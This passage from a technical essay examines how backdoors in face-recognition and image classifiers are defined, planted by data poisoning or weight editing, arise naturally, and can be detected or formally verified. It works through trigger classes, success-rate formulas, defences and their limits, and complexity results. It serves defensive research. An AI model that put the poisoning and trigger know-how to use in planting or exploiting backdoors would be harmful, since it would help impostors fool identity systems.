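The population $D$ determines whose faces count. Suppose a trigger works every time for one group that makes up 100 of the 2,000 impostors, and never for anyone else. Its success rate is 5%, so the system passes at $\theta = 0.90$, although anyone in that group can use the trigger at will. An evaluator can demand that the inequality hold for each group separately, but this requires more photographs. The population also has to cover the conditions of use, because photographs from a single afternoon would overstate how well the sticky note of Le Roux and colleagues works on other days.

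The targets in $G$ raise a similar problem, because some of them have not enrolled yet. An evaluator can test a sample of people in their place, but this supports a claim about typical targets, not about every target. The sample could easily miss a backdoor that responds to a particular future employee.

All the formulas with a target $t$ assume that the enrolled photograph is clean. They cover an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger only if the embedding of $g(y)$, where $y$ is the accomplice's photograph, replaces the enrolled embedding $e_t$. Without that change, the backdoored network of Le Roux and colleagues, which matched 97.8% of triggered pairs, might satisfy the formulas.

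Raising the match threshold $\tau$ lowers the triggered match rate, which can turn a fail on impersonation into a pass, but it also makes evasion easier. The evaluator should therefore test both properties at the threshold the system will use in service. If the operator later changes the threshold, the result no longer applies.

The choice of components can also change the result. At $\theta = 0.50$, the network with the 97.8% match rate fails on its own, but the complete system, which let through 19.8% of pairs, passes. Both results are correct, but a buyer who plans to use the network with a different anti-spoofing stage needs the result for the network alone.

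What belongs in $T$ also depends on the boundary of the system. An embedding network is meant to match a photograph of the target on a screen to the target, so the photograph cannot be a trigger for that network. If the system includes an anti-spoofing stage, the photograph belongs in $T$, because that stage is meant to stop it. The attack by Iwamatsu and colleagues used a trigger of this kind.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by properties of the computing environment, such as numerical precision, whatever the image contains. No set of image transformations covers such a backdoor, so the definition has to treat the software and hardware as part of $S$. A test on the evaluator's machine gives little evidence about how the network behaves on a different one. The backdoors in the paper use very large weights and would be obvious on inspection. The paper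 also outlines a variant triggered only by the combination of a certain precision and a bright pixel in the top left corner.

### Why the trigger class has to be declared

$T$ has to be restricted, because no useful system can withstand every transformation. An unrestricted $T$ includes the operation that replaces any face with a perfect mask of the target. This is the constant function $g(x) = m_t$, where $m_t$ looks exactly like $t$. Any system that reliably recognises $t$ will also accept the mask, so the impersonation property is false. The evasion property fails in the same way, because a bag over the head is also a constant function and hides everyone. A system could prevent impersonation by accepting nobody, or evasion by accepting everybody, but it would then be useless.

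The master key property is an exception because a mask of one person matches only that person, which barely affects an average over thousands. Inuma and colleagues can therefore include every possible object in their set $\mathcal{A}$. They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's face, but this assumption would not fix the impersonation property, because the set of all possible objects includes a mask of the victim whether or not the attacker knows enough to make it.

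One way to exclude the mask is to limit the size of the change. Pham and Sun do this because replacing the whole image with a trigger is "hardly interesting in practice". For a face system, the limit has to depend on whether the input is an aligned face or an uncropped photograph. Glasses cover a small part of an aligned face, but a patch of the same size in an uncropped photograph could contain a tiny portrait of the target, which the detector might find instead of the real face.

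Evasion needs a different restriction, since a bag is simple and a guard would notice it. Allowing only things people normally wear where the system is used works better than counting only cases where the system reports an ordinary face that matches nobody, although somebody has to draw up the list of things. The second restriction excludes the bag, but it also excludes backdoors that make the detector overlook a face, which would be just as useful to someone avoiding a street camera.

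A size limit does not separate triggers from adversarial examples if the change may depend freely on the image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a function that moves each image by at most a small distance and produces the target label with high probability. Such a function can alter every image differently. If $T$ contains all functions of this kind, then "one function works on a share $\theta$ of the images" means the same as "a share $\theta$ of the images have some alteration that works", so the order of the quantifiers no longer matters and the property is again about adversarial examples. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that differ arbitrarily from image to image, but would still allow a fixed rule whose effect depends on the image, such as a colour filter.

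The opposite mistake is to make $T$ so small that the property is true but uninformative. If $T$ contains only white squares in the bottom right corner, a network with a sunglasses backdoor correctly passes. Limiting $T$ to a trigger someone has already found is not much better. Abad and colleagues applied two published repair methods to backdoored classifiers of small photographs in ten categories, where chance is 10%. The original triggers then worked only 7% to 21% of the time. Other alterations, which they optimised to push the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger, still worked 63% to 87% of the time. Because they fitted these alterations to each image separately, part of that success may come from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. Even so, a repaired network that passes a check for its old trigger may have kept most of its backdoor.

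Testing a classifier against one class of objects also reveals little about its vulnerability to another. Tong and colleagues retrained their five clean classifiers with a defence against rectangular patches. One retrained classifier identified more than 70% of people correctly despite adversarial stickers or eyeglass frames, but it remained very vulnerable to patterned face masks. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained classifiers.

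A useful class has to lie between these extremes, and there is a precedent for declaring one. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing anti-spoofing systems, defines the error rate separately for each type of attack object (Busch 2024, slides). Perfect results on a printed photograph therefore cannot hide frequent failures on a silicone mask. The formula's "for every $g$ in $T$" has the same effect. A definition on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech website on product regulation, also separates the types of object for complete identification systems, and it measures how often an impostor's object makes the system return the targeted person.

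For wearable triggers, the class can be a list of objects and colours. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, work with items such as green sunglasses and red hats. What the list should include depends on where the system will run. Zehavi and colleagues point out that border officers can ask travellers to take off glasses and other accessories, so an evaluator of a staffed gate could reasonably leave those out and concentrate on make-up, tattoos and facial expressions. For a street camera, the list has to include whatever people wear outdoors.

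## Whether a backdoor has to be planted by someone

None of the formulas so far refers to an attacker. They cover only whether a trigger exists, and a network can acquire one by accident. Suppose two companies each train a network to recognise the same list of people, and the two networks give the same answer to every possible image. Both identify anyone in red sunglasses as a certain celebrity. At the first company, an attacker added photographs of other people in red sunglasses to the training data under the celebrity's name. At the second, nobody interfered, but the celebrity wore red sunglasses in most of her photographs and nobody else wore them, so the network learned to treat the glasses as part of her face.

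A behavioural definition depends only on a network's answers, so both networks must get the same verdict. If red sunglasses are in the trigger class, both fail. A definition by origin depends on how the response got into the network, so only the first network has a backdoor under that definition. The second is a clean model because nobody planted anything in it, but it is still not backdoor-free in the sense of the formulas.

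### Could a celebrity's sunglasses really do this?

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to the second case. They photographed ten volunteers and trained a classifier to tell them apart. As a baseline for more elaborate attacks, they added correctly labelled photographs of one volunteer, the target, wearing sunglasses to the training set. They then checked whether the classifier mistook another volunteer in sunglasses for the target.

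The attack worked for one of the five pairs of volunteers, with a success rate of 35.0% when the added photographs made up 5% of the target's images and 81.5% when they made up 10%. For the other four pairs, the rate was zero at both levels. The susceptible pair had a rate of 26.2% even with no added photographs, perhaps because the target's everyday eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. Removing the training photographs with strong trigger features greatly reduced the success rate.

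Sunglasses can therefore become a natural trigger, but this is far from certain. Each rate is for a single impostor, so none shows that a pair of glasses would work for everybody. Dao and colleagues did not test a case as extreme as a celebrity who wears the same pair in most of her photographs.

Their baseline also makes it harder to tell whether a backdoor was planted. The added photographs were genuine and their labels were correct. An attacker could select such photographs to create a trigger, but the same trigger could arise by accident if the target just likes wearing sunglasses. The training sets and the resulting networks could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the data or the weights cannot reveal whether anyone intended the trigger.

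### Natural triggers in clean models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that ignores origin altogether. They compare backdoors to flaws in ordinary software, which attackers can exploit whether or not a programmer put them there on purpose. Let $f$ be a classifier, $g$ a transformation of the image, $y_t$ the target label and $L$ a measure of how wrong an answer is. Let $h(x)$ be what a person would see in image $x$. The classifier has a backdoor vulnerability if some $g$ satisfies

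$$\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(x),y\big)\le\eta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f(g(x)),y_t\big)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,L\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big)\le\gamma,$$

where $\eta$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are small. In words, the classifier is accurate on ordinary images, the transformation sends most of the victims' images to the target, and people still see what they saw before.

The condition on human perception limits what counts as a trigger, as the restricted trigger class did earlier. Red sunglasses can be a trigger because people still see the impostor wearing them, but a perfect mask of the target cannot, because people would see the target. Nobody can write down $h$, so in practice Tao and colleagues limit the distance between the original and the altered image, measured in pixels or in features such as colour style.

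They then searched 56 normally trained models from public repositories and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In one classifier of everyday photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target label. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In 20 classifiers of small photographs in ten categories, natural patches worked on 76% to 96% of the test images. Three existing scanners designed for planted triggers found only 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers in the same 56 models, all of them patches.

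Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues optimised triggers to work on three networks at once, then tested them on networks of other designs trained on the same images. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. An attacker with a similar training set may therefore be able to find a natural trigger without accessing the deployed network.

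The count of 315 depends on a loose standard for what people would overlook. One type of trigger replaces half of a picture with half of a picture from another category, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. In face recognition, this would be like covering half of an impostor's face with half of the target's, which is closer to the mask than to the sunglasses. Also, none of the 56 models was a face recogniser. The closest evidence for faces comes from Tong and colleagues, whose shared eyeglass patterns worked far better on some clean classifiers than on others. Pham and Sun's clean digit classifier, with its two accidental patches, offers similar evidence.

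Researchers also disagree about which accidental triggers count as natural backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that process program code, reserves the term for features that occur in the training data and that the model wrongly learned to rely on. The celebrity's glasses fit this definition. An optimised patch that resembles nothing in the data might count only as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many inputs. Tao and colleagues instead define universal perturbations as imperceptible pixel changes with no particular target, so they count a visible patch that leads to a chosen label as a natural backdoor, whatever it looks like.

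Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) use the word "natural" in a different sense in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. They searched two large public image collections for objects that often appear alongside others, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They then relabelled the images containing a chosen object as a target class and trained classifiers on the result. The classifiers assigned 68% of images with the object to the target class, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%. These backdoors were planted, because the labels were changed even though the photographs were not.

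The comparison networks in that study, trained without the false labels, assigned none of the images containing the object to the target. Appearing often in the training photographs was evidently not enough to make the object a trigger for an arbitrary label. It probably has to appear mainly with one label, as the red sunglasses do with the celebrity. Attackers may not need to photograph anyone wearing a trigger object, because public collections already contain suitable images.

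### Functional cleanliness

Some definitions are meant to be behavioural but still refer to an attacker. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) define a clean classifier in order to prove that a certain attack escapes efficient detection. They call a classifier functionally clean if it performs its intended task on ordinary inputs and is not susceptible to an "attacker-planted trigger" that induces targeted behaviour. They describe this condition as "purely behavioral", and explain that any classifier that agrees with a clean one on the label of every input is also clean.

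The two sunglasses networks show that these statements conflict, so one of the two phrases must be dropped. No attacker touched the second network, so it is functionally clean. The first network gives every input the same label as the second does, so it must be clean as well. But the first network is susceptible to a trigger that an attacker planted, so it is not clean.

The rest of the paper suggests dropping "attacker-planted". Choudhary and colleagues define a "backdoor-injected" classifier by two conditions, a high attack success rate and nearly normal accuracy on clean inputs, and neither mentions injection. An accidental trigger would satisfy both if it changed the image little enough. They also argue that any sound detector must give the same verdict on two models that classify identically.

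The proof compares the backdoored network with a reference network, which is an honestly trained network with random noise added that is too weak to change any of its classifications. Under a behavioural definition, an honestly trained network can still have a backdoor, and the findings of Tao and colleagues suggest that many do, in the form of natural triggers. The noise would leave those triggers in place. If the reference network has such triggers, a behavioural detector would be right to reject both networks and would not need to tell them apart.

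A definition can also consistently keep "attacker-planted" and drop the rule about identical labels. The reference network is then clean because adding random noise doesn't plant a backdoor. But under this definition, whether a network is clean depends on its history, which a detector that sees only the network has to infer from the weights.

### A definition that compares two trainings

A formula can include the history itself. *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation* (Bensalem, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for specifying properties of learning systems, including the absence of backdoors. The language uses temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Huang's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, give the backdoor formula.

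It starts from resistance. Let $d$ be a training set, $r$ a change added to an image, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different weights $w$. Write $P(w \mid d)$ for their distribution and $P(y \mid x+r, w)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$. Training on $d$ gives resistance, written $R(d)$, if

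$$\neg\exists r\;\forall x\;\forall y:\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w\mid d)}\,P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid x+r,w)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w\mid d)}\,P(y\mid x+r,w).$$

In words, no single change makes the attacker's label at least as probable as every other label on every image, averaging over training runs. With $d_{\text{train}}$ for the usual data and $d_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's, the absence of a backdoor is

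$$\neg\Diamond\big(\text{training}\,\wedge\,R(d_{\text{train}})\,\wedge\,\neg R(d_{\text{train}}\cup d_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

The diamond means "at some time in the future" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula means that there will never be a training run where the usual data would give resistance but the usual data plus the adversary's would not.

The formula separates the two sunglasses networks as intended. The first company's data would have produced a resistant network without the attacker's photographs but did not with them, so the first network violates the formula. At the second company, $d_{\text{adv}}$ is empty, so the bracket requires $R(d_{\text{train}})$ to be both true and false. This is impossible, so the formula holds however strongly the network responds to the glasses.

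However, like the simple patch formula, this formula counts a system as resistant if a single image withstands the trigger. Replacing "for every $x$" with a share $\theta$ of images fixes this but exposes another problem. If the second company's data already produce a sunglasses trigger by accident, then $R(d_{\text{train}})$ is false, so the formula would still hold if an attacker added a backdoor for green hats. Comparing the effect of the same change $r$ with and without the added data would solve this.

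The formula also covers only poisoning. Zehavi and colleagues edited the weights directly, so there was no $d_{\text{adv}}$ for the formula to compare.

To evaluate it, an auditor would need the training data divided into honest and adversarial parts, the target label, the training procedure, and enough computing power to train many networks on each version of the data. They would also need a way to show that no suitable $r$ exists. A buyer who has only the finished network has none of this. Even an auditor with all the data usually does not know which photographs the adversary contributed, because the audit is meant to find that out.

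An auditor who suspects one data supplier can treat that supplier's photographs as $d_{\text{adv}}$ and retrain without them. This could show that the photographs caused the trigger, but not that the supplier meant them to. The result could be the same if the supplier had innocently provided the celebrity's photographs, because the formula tests only causation and assumes that the supplier is an adversary.

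### Telling a planted trigger from a feature of the data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, the training data cannot reveal which photographs an attacker added. A learning algorithm treats a trigger like any other feature that helps predict a label, such as whiskers or a grass background.

They support this with examples rather than a general proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in a large image collection and left the labels unchanged. Each altered image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, but a network trained on the collection tended to label other images "cat" when someone added a hat to them. In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else was enough to make a network label it "tennis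 ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a network more likely to label them "deer".

Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how an attacker can violate those assumptions. Some defences rely on poisoned images forming a separate cluster inside the network, which an attacker who knows the defence can prevent. Some rely on the trigger being small, but the hats were not small. Others rely on poisoned images not helping the network classify clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned images can help.

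Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average score for the labelled answer on images with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random part of the data. They tested the defence on eight poisoned training sets of small photographs. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data, or a fifth in one case, and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by one to three percentage points.

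In one of the eight cases, the assumption failed at first because the training set contained so many poisoned images that a random half of it was enough to plant the backdoor fully, and adding one more image made no difference. Using random samples of 30% instead solved the problem.

The method finds influential photographs, whether or not they are malicious. If the red sunglasses were the strongest feature in the second company's data, the method would flag the celebrity's own pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this. They argue that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and that there is no reason for a defence to target the weaker one. Their solution therefore judges data by its effect on the model's behaviour, regardless of where the data came from.

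The argument applies to someone who has only images and labels. An investigator may also have upload logs, earlier versions of the dataset, invoices and witnesses. These can show who added the photographs, but not what the network will do.

### The operator and the investigator

The operator of a border gate should use a behavioural definition, because an impostor in red sunglasses passes as the celebrity equally often with either network. If the purchase contract promises only that nobody planted a backdoor, the second network satisfies it, and the operator and the people enrolled bear the risk of natural triggers. Even with the first network, the operator may have to prove that someone planted the backdoor before making a claim.

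Under a behavioural acceptance test, the supplier bears that risk, because an honestly trained network may fail. Repairs can also reduce accuracy. When Tao and colleagues retrained one classifier against the natural patches they found, the patches' success rate fell from 95% to 27% and accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Triggers that replaced half the picture still worked every time. A supplier can reasonably insist that the contract specify the trigger class and the value of $\theta$ beforehand, so that an honestly trained network has a chance of passing.

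A backdoor's origin still helps the operator judge how dangerous it is. Someone knows about a planted trigger from the start and presumably means to use it, whereas a natural one may go unnoticed for years. On the other hand, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone can potentially exploit natural adversarial examples, while the backdoors it constructs work only for people with a secret key. Red sunglasses require no key, so anyone who learns about them can buy a pair. The origin also affects what the operator does next. If the backdoor arose by accident, the operator needs more varied photographs of the celebrity, but if someone planted it, the operator needs to look for other backdoors and for whoever had access.

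An investigator assigning blame needs to define a backdoor by its origin. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead of "natural trojans" because the word "trojan" implies intent. The main problem it describes is that detectors will flag clean models, which it counts as false positives. Such an alarm can still be correct for the operator, since the trigger may work, but it would be false as an accusation against the second company.

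The best evidence of an attack would be wrong labels, such as dozens of photographs of other people in red sunglasses under the celebrity's name. Even this would not be conclusive if the company labelled its photographs automatically, as in Unnervik's example, because the software might have mistaken people in red sunglasses for the celebrity. The investigator would have to find out who or what assigned the labels, which is possible only if the company kept records when it assembled the data.

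## Proving that no trigger of a declared kind exists

A network fails a behavioural definition if even one trigger in the class works, so a checker must rule out every trigger in the class before passing it. Even a patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels, each with 256 possible levels, can take about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> forms at every position in the image. That is too many to try one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. Pham and Sun, whose definition appeared earlier, built a method that does this for small classifiers of handwritten digits.

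### One patch for K images

The method of Pham and Sun takes a patch size, a target name and a success rate $\theta$ as input, then runs many rounds. Each round draws $K$ test images at random and checks whether a single patch could make the network give all of them the target's name. Suppose $K$ is 5 and the patch measures 3 by 3 pixels. The patch fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions in a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the method checks them in turn.

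At each position, it replaces the nine pixels under the patch with nine unknowns, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The same nine unknowns appear in all five images, so a solution has to be a single patch that works on all of them.

The next step is to determine which scores the network can produce as the unknowns vary. Computing them exactly takes too long except for small networks, so Pham and Sun use abstract interpretation, a technique from software analysis that replaces the exact set of possible values with a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron. Suppose a patch pixel $v$ feeds two neurons that compute $v$ and $1-v$, and the target's score is their sum. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the intervals put the score between 0 and 2. If the best rival name has a fixed score of 1.5, the intervals cannot rule out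 an attack. But the true score is $v + (1-v) = 1$ for every $v$, so no attack exists.

Pham and Sun use a more precise version called DeepPoly, which also bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer. Substituting these expressions into one another gives a score of exactly 1 in the example. Some looseness remains because neurons are not linear. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ can be anything from −1 to 1, DeepPoly bounds the output between straight lines, and the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. At $z = 0$ the neuron outputs 0, but the bounds allow values up to 0.5. These errors can grow from layer to layer.

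The result for each image is a set of linear inequalities, plus the condition that the target's score is higher than every other score. A solver looks for values of the nine unknowns that satisfy all of these for all five images. If no such values exist, no patch works at that position, because the enclosure contains every output the network can produce. If this holds at all 676 positions, the round is safe. The argument up to this point is a proof and uses no statistics.

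The solver may find a solution only because the bounds are loose, so the method tries the patch on the real network. If the patch fails, a numerical search looks for another that works on all $K$ images. If either step yields a working patch, the method measures its success rate on the whole test set. A patch that reaches $\theta$ is a counterexample, and the network fails the check. Otherwise, the round counts as not safe.

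### From safe rounds to a success rate

Suppose a trigger with a success rate of at least $\theta$ exists. It fools all $K$ randomly drawn images with a probability of at least $\theta^K$, and such a round cannot be safe. The probability of a safe round is therefore at most

$$1-\theta^K = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

for $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$. If more than 41% of all possible rounds are safe, no such trigger exists.

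To decide this from a limited number of rounds, Pham and Sun use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares two values for the probability of a safe round, $p_0 = 0.41 + \delta$ and $p_1 = 0.41 - \delta$. After $n$ rounds, of which $z$ were safe, the test accepts the network if

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

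where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the tolerated probabilities of the two possible errors. With $\alpha = \beta = \delta = 0.01$, the right side is 0.0101, and every safe round multiplies the left side by about 0.952. An unbroken run of safe rounds reaches the limit after 95 rounds. In Pham and Sun's example, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the digit 0 took exactly 95 rounds. The digit 2 took 188, which by the same formula means that 55 of them were not safe.

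The evidence is much stronger than these settings suggest. If a trigger with a success rate of 0.9 existed, the probability of 95 safe rounds in a row would be about 10<sup>−37</sup>, and that of just six in a row would be below 1%. The test needs so many rounds because, with a $\delta$ of 0.01, it must distinguish 0.42 from 0.40, a difference that matters only for borderline networks.

The choice of $K$ is a compromise. With $K = 1$, the method tests whether some patch fools the network on a single image. This is a test for adversarial examples, and a typical network fails most rounds. A large $K$ makes the solver's problem harder and brings $\theta^K$ close to zero, so the test needs more rounds. The method becomes impractical when $\theta$ is small. The gate with three attempts, discussed earlier, required a $\theta$ of about 3.5%. A trigger that weak would fool the network on all of five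 random images only once in 19 million rounds, so ruling it out with 99% confidence would take about 88 million safe rounds in a row.

### Results on 51 digit networks

Pham and Sun trained 45 small networks with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. They added six larger ones from earlier work, including three convolutional networks, the type usually used in face recognition. All 51 were trained on clean data. For each network and each of the ten digits as target, they first checked whether any single 3-by-3 patch could make the network classify all of the first 100 test images as the target, excluding images that it misclassified or already assigned to the target. The method proved that no such patch existed in 455 of the 510 cases. The checks took between 14 seconds and nearly six hours for the small networks, and between six minutes and four hours for the larger ones.

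The 455 proofs show less than they seem to because they use the weak form of the definition, which requires only one resistant image.

The full test with $\theta$ needs many such checks, and Pham and Sun ran it on only six of the small networks. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, it cleared three networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine of them. The table gives the average time per target digit. Sigmoid and tanh neurons have a smooth curve instead of the ReLU's bend.

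| Network | θ = 0.9, K = 5 | θ = 0.8, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 32 min | 56 min |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 neurons | 5 h 42 min | 9 h 12 min |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 47 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 h 57 min | 10 h (time limit) |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 1 h 54 min | 51 min |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 neurons | 10 h (time limit) | 10 h (time limit) |

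An average equal to the time limit means the method reached no verdict for any digit. The small tanh network is the clean one mentioned earlier. At $\theta = 0.8$, the method found working patches in it for the digits 2 and 5. Pham and Sun suggest that these patches are universal adversarial perturbations, which qualify as triggers when the required success rate is as low as 0.8.

They also trained 45 poisoned networks, with a white square in one corner as the trigger. The attack worked in 33 of them, and in all 33 the search found exactly that square, in 50 seconds on average. But they gave the search only images on which they already knew the square worked, and an evaluator who does not know the trigger cannot select images this way.

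An evaluator can also declare a trigger shape other than a square, such as an eyeglass frame, or use a square large enough to cover any shape the trigger might have. The proof is still valid with the larger square, but the additional free pixels loosen the bounds and make the method more likely to end without a verdict. To check for a backdoor that works only when one particular person wears the trigger, the evaluator can use only photographs of that person. Reflections are much harder to cover because a formula for the altered image would have to describe where the reflection falls.

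### Using existing verifiers

VPN, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses existing general-purpose neural network verifiers without modification. It takes one test image and uses the verifier to search for patch values that would make the network identify the image as the target. If the verifier finds some, VPN tries them on the other test images. If they fail on too many, it excludes those exact values and searches again. Once more than $k$ images have no working patch, where $k$ is the number of failures the definition permits, VPN reports that the network is free of poisoning.

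VPN can declare that a patch position has no trigger without proving it. Forbidding one exact combination of pixel values leaves all its near copies available, so the search loop could go on almost indefinitely. If it reaches the 30-minute time limit, VPN records that the position has no trigger, just as it does when the verifier has proved this. A verdict of "free of poisoning" is therefore proved only for the positions where the search finished within the limit.

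The method is more convincing when it finds a trigger than when it finds none, because anyone can test the trigger. Sun and colleagues used this to test networks too large for their verifiers. They trained a small network on the same poisoned data, found a trigger in it and tried that trigger on the large network. Triggers from two small digit networks worked on 40% to 81% of images when tried on two convolutional networks, the larger of which had 746,138 weights. A trigger found in a traffic sign classifier after 85 minutes worked on just over 30% of images in that classifier and on 60% in one more than three times the size.

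A proof that a small network has no trigger does not carry over to the large network, which may still have one, and Sun and colleagues only outline how one might extend the proof to the large one. In clean networks, a single patch worked on 57% of images in one network of a simple design and 68% in another, but the patches found there did not transfer to convolutional networks trained on the same images.

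### The distance from digits to faces

The aligned face images described at the beginning are much larger than digit images and are in colour, so each pixel has three values. The table compares the digit experiments with a search for a 15 by 15 pixel patch on an aligned face, the size of one of the triggers that Le Roux and colleagues planted.

| | Digit | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the input | 28 × 28 = 784 | 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 |
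| Free values in the patch | 3 × 3 = 9 | 15 × 15 × 3 = 675 |
| Positions of the patch | 26 × 26 = 676 | 98 × 98 = 9,604 |
| Possible targets | 10 | everyone enrolled |

Pham and Sun's analysis shows computing time growing in proportion to the number of positions and to the cube of the widest layer. If the widest layer grew as much as the input, by a factor of 48, the computation would take about 1.6 million times as long, and the half hour per target for their smallest network would become about 90 years. This estimate is crude, since they used an ordinary 16-core computer and later tools run on much faster graphics processors. It also leaves out the looser bounds that come with deeper networks and 675 free values, which could leave the result undecided however long the computation runs.

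The step from names to embeddings is less of a problem. A system accepts an embedding as a given person if it is within a certain angle of that person's enrolled embedding $e_t$. The accepted embeddings form a cone, which solvers can handle in place of the condition that the target has the highest score. However, the proof would cover only that one enrolled embedding, so every new enrolment would need another proof.

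By 2026, general verifiers could handle networks far larger than those of Pham and Sun. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by proof or counterexample. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values, four times as many inputs as an aligned face. Eighteen questions concerned this network, covering changes from a single pixel to the whole image, and the winner's overall score implies that it settled at least some of them. Size alone therefore does not rule out verifying a face network.

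The questions are easier, though. A typical question is whether a limited change to one fixed image can alter the network's answer. None of the competition's 30 sets of questions concerned faces or a single trigger that works across many photographs. The format for stating questions is no longer an obstacle, because a version released in 2026 allows a question to involve the same network several times, which is necessary when several images share a trigger.

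Many of the networks were also unusually easy to verify. The competition included classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, closer in size to face networks, but their developers had used a verifier's bounds during training, which is not done for ordinary face networks.

### "Exists" followed by "for all"

Better tools would narrow the gap, but Wurm proved in September 2026 that some of the difficulty lies in the question itself. A robustness question is a "for all" question, such as whether the network gives every slightly altered version of a photograph the same name as the original. A single version that gets a different name refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Questions that a short, easily checked counterexample can refute form the class co-NP.

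Checking for a trigger means deciding whether there exists a patch such that, for all images with that patch, the network outputs the target's name. A single run of the network cannot confirm a proposed patch, because the patch must work on every possible image. Questions with this "exists, for all" form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, one level above NP. Wurm proved that finding a trigger in a ReLU network is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, meaning as hard as any question in the class, if each patch pixel takes one of a finite list of values.

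The proof turns logical formulas into networks. A small example has two yes-or-no variables, $u$ and $v$, and two clauses, "$u$ or $v$" and "$u$ or not $v$". The patch is one pixel that holds $u$, and the rest of the image holds $v$. The network counts the true clauses and outputs the target's name if the count is below 1.5. If $u$ is 1, both clauses are true and the network does not output the target's name. If $u$ is 0, one clause is false whatever $v$ is, so the network always outputs the target's name and a black pixel is a trigger. Larger formulas work the same way, and deciding whether some setting of the $u$ variables leaves at least one clause false for every setting of the $v$ variables is a standard $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem.

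An evaluator with a perfect robustness verifier could check every possible patch with one query each, but there are far too many patches. Even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers, Wurm's theorem implies that no strategy can always succeed with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, in which each level allows one more alternation between "exists" and "for all" than the level below. A collapse would mean that beyond some level, further alternations add no difficulty. Most complexity theorists believe that each level is harder than the one below, but nobody has proved that a collapse is impossible.

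The theorem covers the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check. It also assumes that the trigger must work on every image in an infinite set, such as all possible images. With a finite list of test photographs, anyone can check a proposed patch by running the network once on each photograph, and the problem drops to a lower level of complexity. In principle, one large query about many copies of the network that share the same patch is then enough. Wurm presents the theorem as a lower limit on the difficulty of Pham and Sun's task, but the limit does not apply because their definition uses a finite test set. With a finite list, however, any claim about other faces rests on sampling.

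### Pixels with continuous values

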